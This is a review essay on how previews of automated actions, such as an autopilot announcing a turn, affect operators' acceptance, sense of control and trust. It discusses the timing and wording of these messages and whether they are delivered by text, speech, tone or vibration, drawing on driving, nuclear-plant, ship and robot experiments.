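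The display also helped people judge how reliable the system was. After each imposed choice, and before they saw the tick or cross, participants rated how far they agreed with it from 1 to 8. Their average agreement rose from 4.94 for the least reliable system to 6.28 for the most reliable. The display mattered on the hard trials, where participants choosing for themselves were right only two times in three. On those trials, people who saw the numbers agreed more with each better system, while people who didn't see them agreed more with the best system than with the worst, but not reliably more than with the middle one. This is a small gain in trust calibration, on the trials where people were least able to check the answer for themselves.

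When participants made their own choices, they were right 82 percent of the time with the numbers and 79 percent without them. Nearly all of that gain came from the most reliable system. This makes sense, because people seldom benefit from following a number from a system that performs worse than they do.

The numbers significantly raised satisfaction only with the least reliable system, where they did not significantly improve people's choices. With the most reliable system, they improved choices without significantly raising satisfaction. Designers therefore can't take a rise in satisfaction as a sign that a display is helping people decide. People may find a system less annoying if it shows a low number before it makes a mistake, which would be a reasonable preference.

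### Whether felt control explains the gain

This group of researchers has given two accounts of why previews should raise acceptance, and the two predict slightly different things. Berberian gave the earlier one in the summary of *Mediated AGency for human machine Interface Conception and evaluation*, a project that the French national research agency (ANR) funded from December 2015. He assumed that interfaces built on the psychology of agency would be "more predictable, and therefore more acceptable and more controllable". On this account, predictability leads separately to acceptance and to control, so a pilot could come to accept the autopilot because its turns no longer surprise her, even if she feels no more in control of them.

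Pagliari and colleagues later proposed that the sense of agency mediates the effect of explanations on acceptance. In their account, explaining the system's decision makes operators feel more in control, and that feeling makes them accept the system. If they are right, a preview that doesn't make operators feel more in control should do little for acceptance.

They support this with the study by Le Goff and colleagues, which they read as showing that a weaker sense of agency "directly affects system acceptability". But Le Goff and colleagues varied the messages, so any change in felt control came with a change in messages. If the messages raised felt control and acceptance together, Berberian's account would explain the result just as well. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same preview and change felt control in some other way. A weaker test would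 be to check whether people who feel more in control with the same preview also accept the system more.

In their 2023 experiment, Vantrepotte and colleagues expected any loss of agency caused by lower reliability to come with a loss of acceptability. Instead, the interval between the key press and the sound seemed shortened most with the least reliable system, by an average of 159 milliseconds, compared with 127 for the most reliable. If this shortening measures agency, participants felt most in control with the system they accepted least.

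They suggest that people put more mental effort into a task when the assistant is unreliable, and that the perceived shortening of the interval reflects this effort, while acceptability reflects the control people actually experience. This is plausible and fits the finding that reliability changed the interval estimates only when the system displayed its confidence, which gave people a sign of how much effort they needed.

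If interval estimates measure effort, the experiment also has no measure of felt control to compare with acceptance, so it can't test the mediation account. Vantrepotte and colleagues deliberately left out direct ratings of control because they worried that participants who had just reported feeling in control would then call the system acceptable to be consistent. The worry is sensible, but it applies equally to earlier studies that collected both ratings from the same people, and this bias may have made the link between control and acceptance look stronger there than it is.

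According to their abstract, people felt a stronger sense of agency with the system that showed its confidence. In the detailed analysis, showing confidence had no significant overall effect on the interval estimates, but it changed how they varied with reliability and with who made the choice. The earlier 2022 finding, which used direct ratings as well as intervals, is therefore still better evidence that a confidence display makes people feel more in control.

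### Accepting a system without gaining power over it

Suppose two airliners have the same autopilot, which makes the same turns and mistakes on both, and neither pilot can cancel a turn. Only one pilot sees previews, and she gives the autopilot higher scores. She may have accepted it because she feels in control, although the previews give her no more power over the aircraft and don't make the autopilot more reliable. If a system is poor, higher acceptance might do harm by keeping it switched on.

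Vantrepotte and colleagues (2023) stress that the systems performed equally well whether or not they displayed their confidence, and that people still preferred the ones that did. The researchers count this in favour of such displays. A sceptic would answer that liking the display doesn't show whether the system deserves to be used.

The sceptic's case also has a weakness, because the participants did gain something. When they chose for themselves, the numbers could change their decision, and improved it when the system was good. When the system chose, the numbers could only change how they felt about an action they had to carry out anyway. The experimenters mixed both kinds of trial in every block and collected acceptance scores only at the end, so we cannot tell from the scores whether people valued information they could use or merely liked being told.

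People's sense of control can also differ from their actual control. In the 2022 experiment, participants had a stronger sense of agency when the system imposed the direction than when they could choose it. A year later, when the system displayed no confidence, the interval again seemed to shrink more after imposed choices than after free ones (156 milliseconds compared with 121). In the earlier flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues, however, felt control fell with each increase in automation.

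Perhaps people are glad to let a machine decide when they can hardly see the answer themselves, and then feel that the good result is partly theirs. That would explain the contrast with the flight simulator, where participants had time to work out a heading. But the 2023 data give this explanation little support, because the effect of an imposed choice on interval estimates did not differ significantly between easy and hard trials.

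People can also underestimate how much control they have. Pagliari and colleagues describe experiments in which people felt less control over an event because another person or a robot was present, even though they still had full control of it. So a pilot's report of whether she feels in control is poor evidence of whether she is.

Ueda and colleagues, whose participants tracked a moving bar with a joystick, propose using this gap deliberately. They suggest letting operators keep steering a machine even if it does not act on everything they do, while the automation improves the result. This might well keep an operator's attention on the task, but it could also mislead her when she most needs control. A pilot who believes that her small corrections have been steering the aircraft will expect it to respond when she makes a large one.

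Pagliari and colleagues regard such illusions of control as common when people use machines, and weigh them against the benefit of keeping operators engaged. That benefit can justify an illusion only if engaged operators act when the automation fails. A driving study they cite gives reason for doubt. Reminders got drivers of an automated car to hold the wheel and watch the road, but some still failed to stop the car from hitting an object in its way. The reminders were not previews, however, and the drivers may not have felt any more in control.

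In the 2023 experiment, participants agreed more with the better systems, and the displayed confidence figures widened that difference when the task was hard. Acceptance depended mostly on reliability. The display added only four or five points, far too few to make a bad system look like a good one. This evidence suggests that a preview with a truthful confidence figure is more likely to inform operators than to fool them.

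This answer is limited to truthful confidence numbers, because the experimenters made sure theirs were accurate and did not test a system that displayed high confidence whether it was right or wrong. Participants could learn nothing from such a system's numbers, and would find out how often it failed only from the tick or cross after each trial. A pilot may not get that feedback. If the autopilot turns left and nothing goes wrong, she doesn't learn whether the turn was necessary or whether turning right would have been safer.

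Previews may also have the most influence on the people least able to judge them. In the summary of another ANR-funded project, researchers report that people who doubt their own decisions are more likely to accept a machine's choice, even when it may be wrong. They also found that people tell good decisions from bad ones more easily when they act than when they are passive. A supervising pilot is passive most of the time, and if she has lost track of the traffic, she has good reason to doubt herself. It would then be easy for her to accept a preview such as "Turning left 20°", even if there is another aircraft on the left.

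## What the message should say

A designer could write the preview of the pilot's turn in five versions, shown here with invented figures:

| Version | Message | What the pilot can check |
|---|---|---|
| Action alone | "Turning left 20°" | Whether the turn leads towards any aircraft she already knows about |
| Action and reason | "Turning left 20°, traffic on the right" | Whether there is an aircraft on the right |
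| Action and result | "Turning left 20°, will pass 6 miles clear" | Whether 6 miles is enough and, later, whether the forecast came true |
| Action and confidence | "Turning left 20°, 90% sure" | Nothing directly, but she can decide how carefully to look |
| Everything | "Turning left 20°, traffic on the right, will pass 6 miles clear, 90% sure" | All of the above, if she has time to read it |

These additions matter most when the system is wrong. Suppose it has placed the other aircraft on the right when it is really on the left. A pilot who reads only the action will miss the mistake unless she already knows where the traffic is. If she also reads "traffic on the right", she can look out of the window and see that there is none. The projected result would mislead her, because the system would calculate the 6 miles from the same wrong position. The confidence figure could mislead her too,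 because the system could still be 90% sure.

### The three-level model

Much of the research on content follows a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. The model concerns agents, which are software that pursues a goal with some independence. In a later summary, Chen, Barnes and colleagues describe Level 1 as the agent's current actions and plans, Level 2 as its reasoning, and Level 3 as its projection of future outcomes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also places the uncertainty of those outcomes in Level 3. So "turning left 20°" belongs to Level 1, "traffic on the right" to Level 2, and both "6 miles clear" and "90% sure" to Level 3.

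The levels roughly parallel Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, and *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) lists her theory among the model's sources. But the two don't match for previews. The automation's next action bears mainly on projection, Endsley's third level, while the model includes it in Level 1.

Researchers who test the model usually compare Level 1 with Levels 1 and 2 together, and then with all three. If Level 1 already includes the next action, every participant sees a preview, and the comparison can only show what is worth adding to the preview.

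However, Level 1 doesn't always include the next action. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an interface for a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers, where Level 1 showed the robot's current resources, such as its battery. In an interface for planning uncrewed vehicle missions, Level 1 showed the basic plan. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) found such inconsistencies even between interfaces from the laboratory that proposed the model. They concluded that it was too early to treat the model as validated, and recommended adding a baseline condition to future tests.

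### Telling drivers how and why the car is braking

One driving experiment did have a baseline, and it tested the action and the reason separately. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students steered for themselves, but the car braked automatically when debris or a jaywalker appeared. About a second before the car braked, a voice told one group "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead", and a third "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". A fourth group heard no message.

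Students who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. When the message left out the action, including the reason made no difference to how well people stayed on the road.

Oddly, a message about braking affected steering. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" led drivers to think the car was in charge, so they became passive about steering too. If that is right, a preview that states only the action can push an operator further out of the loop. The experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that drivers who heard the message drifted while looking around for the cause of the braking.

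The researchers recorded six measures of safe driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and the messages affected only this one. A test result this large (F(1,60) = 6.92) would occur by chance about 1 time in 90. If the six measures were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 6 percent. The gap between 2.81 and 1.06 is large, but the finding needs to be replicated before it can justify redesigning a cockpit.

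The researchers had expected drivers to prefer the full message, but those who heard it had the most negative feelings, based on ratings of how anxious, annoyed and frustrated they felt. According to the paper, higher scores mean more positive feelings, yet the group it describes as least positive averaged 15.57 and the group it describes as most positive averaged 11.75. The description of the groups is probably right, and the printed scores presumably measure negative feelings, but that contradicts the stated method.

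Hearing the reason, "Obstacle ahead", made people rate the car more highly, and they did not drive worse. Their combined ratings for how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it was averaged 24.32, compared with 21.35 for people who heard no reason, a moderate difference of a little over half a standard deviation. However, the message doesn't include what the car will do, so it isn't a preview. The drivers could probably guess the action because they knew that the car braked only to prevent collisions, but a pilot who reads "traffic on the right" can't tell whether the aircraft will turn, climb or slow down.

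Koo and colleagues think the full message forced drivers to take in the state of the car and the road at once. They mention that short forms both sides agree on in advance might help. If a pilot learned in training that the autopilot always turns away from the traffic it names, "Left 20°, traffic right" might be enough.

### When a missing reason is fatal

Skraaning and colleagues describe a real case in which operators were told neither what the automation was doing nor why. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing assumed the software would run safely in the background, left it out of the flight manual, and gave pilots no display of what it was doing. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the crews fought a system they could not identify.

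A message saying only "pushing nose down" would have told the pilots what they could already feel. With "pushing nose down, climb too steep", they could have checked the claim against the horizon and their other instruments. We can't know if this would have saved them, as they had little time and may have been dealing with several other warnings. But if automation acts on a false reading, a message that includes the reason can help people see which reading to doubt.

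A message can only help an operator who could do something different after reading it. The same researchers see little reason to add a display to electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects a skid by braking individual wheels, because the driver has no useful decision to make in that fraction of a second.

### What happens as displays show more

Researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports the three-level model. Chen, Barnes and colleagues write that people consistently performed better and trusted agents more as the agents became more transparent. Bhaskara reviewed five early studies, several from the same research programme, and found that adding the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that a further layer of information made it worse in some studies.

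In the one study in her review that measured situation awareness, people understood the situation better when the display showed the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but this gain disappeared when it also showed uncertainty. Trust rose in one study only when the display included uncertainty, but in another it rose when the display showed reasoning, and adding uncertainty had no further effect. On this evidence, showing reasoning, predicted outcomes and uncertainty together is not obviously better for our pilot than showing the reason.

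Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely. They started with 1,714 database records and ended with 17 articles that tested the effect of transparency in safety-critical work. Nine measured situation awareness, and all 17 compared a display that showed less with one that showed more. The results depended on what the operator had to do:

| Operator's job | Articles | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
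|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the automation's proposals | 6 | Measured once, with mixed results | No change | Usually more accurate; speed varied |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Unchanged or better | Usually lower | Usually better |
| Only watch | 6 | Better in some, unchanged in others | Mixed | Hardly measured |

The review found its clearest gains in accuracy where operators judged proposals, but those displays are recommendations rather than previews. A supervising pilot is in the second row if she can cancel the turn and in the third if she can only read about it. People in the third group could only watch, so researchers had little performance to measure.

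Twelve of the 17 articles used people without expertise in the task, typically students or local residents. Four used experts, but in two of those the experts were ordinary car drivers, so the only professionals were licensed nuclear operators and airline pilots. One article didn't describe its participants. Students may benefit more from a displayed reason because they lack the experience to work it out themselves, or less because they can't tell a good reason from a bad one. We can't determine from the review which effect is larger.

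The review counted results and did not pool them, because many of the articles reported too few statistics. A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues did pool results. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that it found a large effect of transparency on accuracy and a medium effect on speed. People also depended more on the automation when it was more transparent, which is an improvement if the automation is usually right but dangerous on the occasions when it is wrong.

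### Reasons can persuade people

The same display can increase both accuracy and dependence, as *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) shows. In the experiment, 131 undergraduates each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain changed these values. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and was right 75 percent of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B.

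In half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed which conditions the Recommender had considered, how they changed each value, and the resulting score. This added information let participants see the Recommender's mistakes. If it had overlooked the rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its chart.

With the fuller display, participants accepted good advice more often, decided faster and rated their workload as lower. But they rejected bad advice no more often, even though the evidence against it was on the screen. It is hard to notice that something is missing, and people may take the detail in a calculation as a sign of quality. The page cites an earlier experiment in which more transparency led people to reject less of the bad advice.

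If this carries over to previews, giving a reason would make our pilot less likely to cancel a sound turn, but no better at catching a turn towards traffic. That could still help in everyday operation, since needless cancellations are disruptive, but it would do little about the rare failures that make designers worry about out-of-the-loop operators. It is uncertain whether the finding does carry over, because the mission planners had to find errors in a set of sums, while "traffic on the right" is a single claim that a pilot can check by looking.

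People can also learn the reasons before they start work. In the first of two experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, participants did a simplified ship collision-avoidance task with an imperfect decision aid. Those who learned from the instructions which features of the situation the aid used followed its advice more and performed better. This approach suits designers who are short of screen space, because it adds nothing to the live message. But it can't help with a particular false reading, because the instructions cover what the aid generally uses, not what it has detected this time.

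### When a confidence figure helps

Half of the mission planners also saw how confident the Recommender was. The experimenters told them that "highly confident" meant 90 percent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 percent. These planners did no better than the others on any measure. Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from displaying confidence estimates in their second experiment.

The mission planners did use the information. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its advice, both good and bad, and the gains and losses cancelled out. If the Recommender favors Plan A over Plan B with 60 percent confidence, Plan A is right six times in ten and Plan B four times in ten. Someone who can't check the calculation will therefore be right more often by always accepting Plan A than by sometimes rejecting it on a hunch. A confidence figure can improve decisions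 only by showing people which advice to check most carefully.

This changes when confidence can fall so low that the alternative is better. In McGuirl and Sarter's earlier icing experiment, described in the 2024 paper, the system was right only 25 percent of the time when it displayed low confidence. Pilots benefited from rejecting that advice without checking it, and some reported doing so. Pilots who saw the system's confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability.

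Confidence figures may also be more useful to busy people. The mission planners had one task and 25 seconds for it, so they could check every proposal. Studies that found benefits from graded alarms had given participants a second task to do at the same time. In Vantrepotte and colleagues' dot task, where people had less than a second to see the dots, confidence figures helped people choose mainly when the system was very reliable.

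Our pilot would soon stop noticing "90% sure" if it appeared before every turn. A figure that appeared only when the system was unusually unsure would stand out, and would come when she has most reason to look. None of these experiments tested this, but the 2024 paper suggests studying what happens when low confidence is rare.

### Control-room operators and ship navigators

The most realistic tests of message content are three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. Licensed operating crews worked in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant. In two of the experiments, they ran the plant with many small automatic devices, such as interlocks, which block actions in unsafe conditions, and controllers, which hold quantities like water level steady. These devices can act without the operator noticing,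 so she may see a pump stop without knowing whether it failed or a protection system shut it down.

The experimenters made this activity visible next to the components on the plant displays, added detailed displays for controllers and programs, and used voice messages. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that crews then responded faster to disturbances, noticed more departures from normal operation, completed more of their goals, and found the work less complex. Crews' ratings of their own situation awareness improved only when the voice messages gave what had failed and why. As in the braking car, naming the event without its cause helped less. However, these ratings may partly reflect how confident people feel about their awareness rather than how good it is.

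In the third experiment, a single program carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold, while the crew watched and stepped in if it was interrupted. Some crews had to infer what the program was doing from the plant's readings. Others had additional displays that previewed its next actions in a list, and also showed which step it had reached, any alerts, and what it had done so far.

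The additional displays did not improve situation awareness, workload, goal achievement or the crews' ratings of their own performance. Crews with the displays noticed fewer departures from normal operation and checked plant information less often.

Van de Merwe and colleagues offer two explanations. The crews may not have had the capacity to follow both the plant and the program, and the separate displays may have drawn their eyes away from the plant. In the earlier experiments, much of the information appeared beside the component it described, so crew members who looked at a pump also saw what the automation was doing to it. In the start-up experiment, crews had to choose between looking at the plant and looking at the automation's displays.

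The crews' job had changed as well. Information about a blocked valve helped them decide what to do next when they operated the plant themselves. Once the program was in charge, they had to act only if something went wrong, and a display of smooth progress gave them little reason to examine the plant. The three experiments changed the size of the automation, the location of the information and the crews' role at the same time, so they can't show which change mattered most. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be careful about extending the principle from components to agents.

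Results with ship navigators are more encouraging. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted information from a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and groundings. The researchers developed the displays from observations and interviews with 11 navigators, and refined them in workshops with five. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload. The 2024 paper on mission planning counts the study among those that generally support transparency with expert participants.

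This partly answers the complaint that most participants in the field are students. But the navigators had to understand a display, which is easier than monitoring a program for hours, as the nuclear crews did to some extent. An officer who reads a collision-avoidance display well when asked to in an experiment may not be watching it on a quiet night.

### What a longer message costs

The full message to our pilot has about fourteen words and figures, compared with three in the shortest version. At a normal reading speed of perhaps four words a second, the full message takes three or four seconds to read and the shortest takes less than one. If the lead time is five seconds, she finishes reading the full message just before the aircraft turns and has almost no time to look for the traffic.

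Researchers usually look for this drawback in workload ratings and seldom find it. Only two articles in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues found that more transparency increased workload. In one, people looked longer at a squad robot's displays when the displays showed more symbols. In the other, people reported greater physical demand when a robot gave longer text messages, which the experimenters attributed to extra reading. Most of the other articles found no change in workload, and a few found a decrease.

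Whether extra information is worth including depends on the work it saves. The fuller display in the mission-planning experiment showed the results of sums that participants would otherwise have done in their heads, which may be why they found the task easier. "Will pass 6 miles clear" would save our pilot a difficult calculation, so it may well be worth the second it takes to read. "Traffic on the right" saves her a search, but "90% sure" doesn't replace any work she would otherwise have done.

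Workload ratings can also miss the harm done by extra information. The nuclear crews with additional displays did not report a higher workload than the others, but they noticed less of what was happening in the plant. They may have worked just as hard while looking at the wrong thing. A designer who tests a long preview should therefore measure what operators stop noticing as well as the workload they report. In the car experiment, Koo and colleagues attributed the drivers' negative feelings to having too much to process, but they did not measure workload.

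### Which results isolate the next action

Testing the effect of showing the next action requires showing it to one group and withholding it from another, while keeping everything else the same. Koo and colleagues did this when they compared "Car is braking" with silence, and the announcement made lane-keeping worse. Le Goff and colleagues reported gains from their messages, but the tasks were very different. Le Goff's participants were only supervising, while the message in Koo's study gave drivers a reason to relax when they still had to steer.

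The other experiments mix the next action with something else, or show it to everyone:

- The nuclear start-up displays combined the list of coming actions with alerts and a record of past steps.
- The displays for ship navigators served to give insight into the system's decisions, planned actions and reasoning together.
- The mission planners and the participants in the ship-avoidance task saw a recommendation on every trial, so the experiments tested the information around it.

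Van de Merwe and colleagues describe two studies of uncrewed aircraft that come closer. Operators' situation awareness improved when their screens showed changes to the aircraft's flight paths, but the display could include the past and present path as well as the projected one. Driving experiments that show either the objects a car has detected or its planned path also help to separate the effects of these two kinds of information.

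A robot experiment in the same review tested the effect of adding the projected result to a message. The shorter message gave what the robot saw and what it was doing, such as turning left because of an obstacle on the right. The longer one added that the robot was turning to avoid a collision. The addition did not improve situation awareness, and it raised reported workload. This is a weak test of projected results in general, because anyone who reads that a robot is turning away from an obstacle can guess that it is avoiding a collision, whereas the pilot could not have guessed the distance in "Will pass 6 miles clear".

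A cockpit version of Koo's four groups would be more informative. One group of pilots would see nothing before each turn, and the other groups would see the action, the reason, or both. A few of the turns would have to be wrong, because the earlier experiments suggest that people accept good actions more readily when they see reasons but provide little evidence about bad ones. If pilots who saw only "traffic on the right" caught as many wrong turns as those who also saw "turning left 20°", the benefit would come from directing their eyes to the traffic, and announcing the turn would add little.

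## When and through which sense the message arrives

A pilot can use the message "turning left 20°" only if she notices it in time to respond. Her time to respond depends on when the message appears, and her chance of noticing it depends largely on its form.

### What has to fit into the lead time

To stop an action, an operator has to notice the preview, understand it, decide that the action is wrong, and then intervene. Suppose our pilot needs one second to notice the text, one to read it, two to find the traffic on her screen, and one to reach a cancel button. If the preview appears less than five seconds ahead, the aircraft will begin the turn before she can cancel it. These figures are invented, and the time she needs to notice the text is the least dependable. If she is talking to air traffic control, noticing it may take longer than all the other steps combined.

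In a car, the lead time corresponds to a distance. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres every second (50 ÷ 3.6). If a windshield display draws the planned path three seconds ahead, the line is about 42 metres long. At five seconds, it is about 69 metres long. If the far end of the line runs into a parked van that the car has failed to detect, the driver has three seconds before the car gets there with the shorter line, or five with the longer one.

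Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They cite an average of 2.72 seconds between a takeover request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The car travels 38 metres in that time, and hard braking takes roughly another 12 metres if the car slows by 8 metres per second every second. The driver needs about 50 metres, or 3.6 seconds at the car's initial speed. The three-second line is too short, and the five-second line leaves her nearly 20 metres to spare.

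The driver needs more time at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 130 km/h, the same calculation gives about 180 metres, or almost exactly five seconds of travel, so the five-second threshold would leave no margin.

These calculations use an average, and many drivers are slower. In the studies Liang and colleagues cite, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and a minority of drivers needed much longer than the rest. The average across 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers was only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so they may be a better guide to an operator who is already monitoring the automation. But a driver who sees a line running into a van also has to decide that the line is wrong, which a driver responding to an alarm does not have to do.

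### Messages that come too early

Too little lead time can be dangerous, but a preview can also come too early. If the traffic changes before the turn, the autopilot has to withdraw the announcement or make an unnecessary turn. The pilot may also check her screen, see that the traffic is still far away, and conclude that the message was a mistake.

Liang and colleagues describe a similar problem with takeover requests. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they ignore it. The review concludes that giving drivers more time than they need improves takeovers up to a point, beyond which extra time makes them worse. Liang and colleagues don't put a number on that point, which probably depends on the situation. In one study they reviewed, seven seconds was judged too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

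An early announcement can also describe an action that the automation has not settled on. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, had people play a cooperative cooking video game with a software agent that announced its next task, such as fetching an onion. The agent chose its task again at every time step, so it could announce one task and switch to another a moment later. One participant noticed that this kept happening and started watching the agent's actions instead of its announcements.

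The useful lead time is therefore limited by how far ahead the automation can stick to a plan. An airliner's autopilot can usually commit to its next turn further ahead than the game agent could commit to fetching an onion. If an automation changes its plans often, a shorter lead time may serve the operator better, even if she has to hurry.

### Before the action or after it

The experiments on acceptance did not show whether people value advance notice or simply like being kept informed. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared the two. Its 32 participants sat in a driving simulator built around a real car, which drove itself and never asked them to take over. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each.

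On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, a voice announced the action and its reason seven seconds before the car acted, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, the voice spoke within a second after the action, for example "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." On the remaining drive, the car asked permission before acting, which raises separate questions about approval.

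After each drive, participants rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7. They trusted it significantly more when the explanation came before the action than when it came afterwards or not at all. The average rating for the two drives with unprompted explanations did not differ significantly from the rating without explanations.

The evidence on preference is weaker. Participants preferred the car that explained its actions before taking them to the one that gave no explanation. The paper also reports support for the hypothesis that people prefer explanations before the action to explanations after it, but its list of significant comparisons for preference does not include that comparison.

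Workload and anxiety did not differ significantly between the four drives. Workload averaged only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20 and anxiety 2.6 out of 7, so previews could not have lowered either by much. Riding in a car that does all the driving is undemanding with or without previews, so this result is weak evidence about their effects in a busy cockpit.

The experiment may also have exaggerated the benefit of early messages, because the paper lists different events for each kind of drive. The drive with explanations afterwards included a truck that stopped abruptly ahead, while the drive with explanations beforehand included a slow oversized vehicle and an approaching police car. People may have trusted the car less after a more alarming drive, regardless of when it spoke. Swapping the events between conditions would have removed this doubt.

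Earlier findings are mostly consistent with this. Du and colleagues list three studies in which explanations given before the action improved trust, acceptance or preference. In a fourth, the car explained its takeover requests afterwards, and people understood the system better but did not trust it significantly more. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) cites another direct comparison, by Haspiel and others, that also favoured explanations given before the action. Haspiel's team overlapped heavily with Du's, so the two studies are not independent.

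Announcing an action beforehand probably raises trust in an automated car. The best lead time is unknown, because Du and colleagues tested only one and their participants had no reason to intervene. Two seconds may be enough for someone who only wants to avoid being startled, but someone who has to catch mistakes needs longer.

### What takeover requests show about timing

Researchers have varied lead time far more often with takeover requests. They usually call it the time budget, the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. They most commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds. Liang and colleagues list budgets suggested in the literature, which range from 5 to 15 seconds.

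Drivers given more time take longer to respond. In one study in the review, average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a time budget of three seconds to 3.47 seconds with a budget of eleven, and was 3.08 seconds with fifteen. So a quick response under a short budget doesn't prove that the budget is long enough, because the driver may have skipped checks she would otherwise have made.

Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a buffer. In the studies where they could calculate it, the suggested time budget exceeded the average takeover time by a mean of six seconds, while takeover took 2.65 seconds. If previews need a similar margin, our pilot's lead time should be well above the five seconds she needs when everything goes smoothly.

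However, because a preview usually requires no action, reaction time is a poor measure of how well someone responds to it. If a vivid warning made our pilot grab the controls during a turn the automation was handling properly, she would have reacted quickly, but the preview would have done harm.

Takeover requests and previews also differ in how often they appear. A driver may get one takeover request in a long journey, and will forgive an unpleasant alarm that prevents a crash. A pilot may see dozens of previews on one flight, and is already monitoring the automation when they appear. Findings on how long people need to notice and understand a message carry over reasonably well from takeover requests to previews, but the time budgets and the preference for urgent signals don't.

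### Text, speech, tones and vibration

Each form of message suits some information better than others:

| Form | What it conveys well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Exact actions and figures, which the operator can reread | She is looking elsewhere |
| Speech | An action and its reason, while her eyes are busy | Noise or conversation masks it, or it interrupts her |
| Tone | That something is about to happen | She has to learn what it means, and may find it annoying |
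| Vibration | Left or right, even in a noisy place | She can't feel it or can't decode it |
| Path drawn on the view | Where the vehicle will go in relation to obstacles | It clutters the view, or she isn't looking at it |
| Light or arrow from a robot | Which part of the floor the robot will use | Sunlight washes it out, or people misread it |

Fernandes and Sardinha compared text and speech announcements with the same wording. They analysed data from 38 people, of whom 14 played without announcements, 14 saw the agent's next task in a dark bar at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard it from a synthetic voice. Several people in the text group said they did not notice the messages until later sessions, and one explained that they had been concentrating on the middle of the screen. Everyone in the speech group noticed the announcements.

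Scores and reported workload did not differ significantly between text and speech. But people who heard the announcements felt less of a bond with the agent, rating it 3.23 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for text and 4.65 for no announcements. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a spoken intention sounds like a promise, and that players could not miss the agent repeatedly breaking its promises. This is plausible, but they did not test an agent that kept to its announcements. A synthetic voice that interrupts every few seconds might also irritate people even if its announcements are accurate.

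With a more reliable system, adding a voice to text did little harm. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, showed 340 people online videos of an automated car in six surprising situations, such as stopping abruptly for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. Before the car acted, some participants saw a text explanation, some saw the same text and heard it read aloud, and a control group got no explanation. The shortest explanation named what the car had detected, a longer one added the car's interpretation of it, and the longest also included a prediction, such as the risk of hitting the pedestrian.

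People who heard the text as well as reading it answered slightly more questions about the situation correctly, but the voice accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in scores, compared with about 25 percent for whether people got no explanation or one of the three versions. Adding the voice did not affect trust. It made people significantly more satisfied with the longest explanations, which readers of text alone had liked less than the shorter ones. Perhaps a long message was easier to take in when they could listen and keep watching the road. However, these explanations mostly described the scene instead of the car's next manoeuvre, and participants watched videos at home and did not have to drive.

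Speech also uses up lead time. Saying "turning left twenty degrees" takes about two seconds, while a pilot who is looking at the text can read it in less than one. She can't speed up the voice, and if a radio call makes her miss the word "left", she can't go back to it as she could with text.

A tone is quicker than words, but a pilot learns from it only that something is about to happen, unless she has been taught a code. One tone for left and another for right might work, but crews already have to tell many cockpit sounds apart. Tones may work best for drawing attention to a preview in another form, such as text. Even then, people switch off alarms that annoy them, and the text would then appear without an alert.

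Vibration can reach someone who is looking away in a noisy place. Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, tested it on 40 people in a driving simulator, half of whom wore earplugs and headphones playing white noise. The automated car approached a construction zone and asked them to take over through a symbol on the screen, a vibration in the seat, or both. The average times were as follows:

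| Signal | First steering or braking | Start of the evasive turn |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1.61 s | 2.50 s |
| Vibration | 1.65 s | 2.55 s |
| Both | 1.38 s | 2.13 s |

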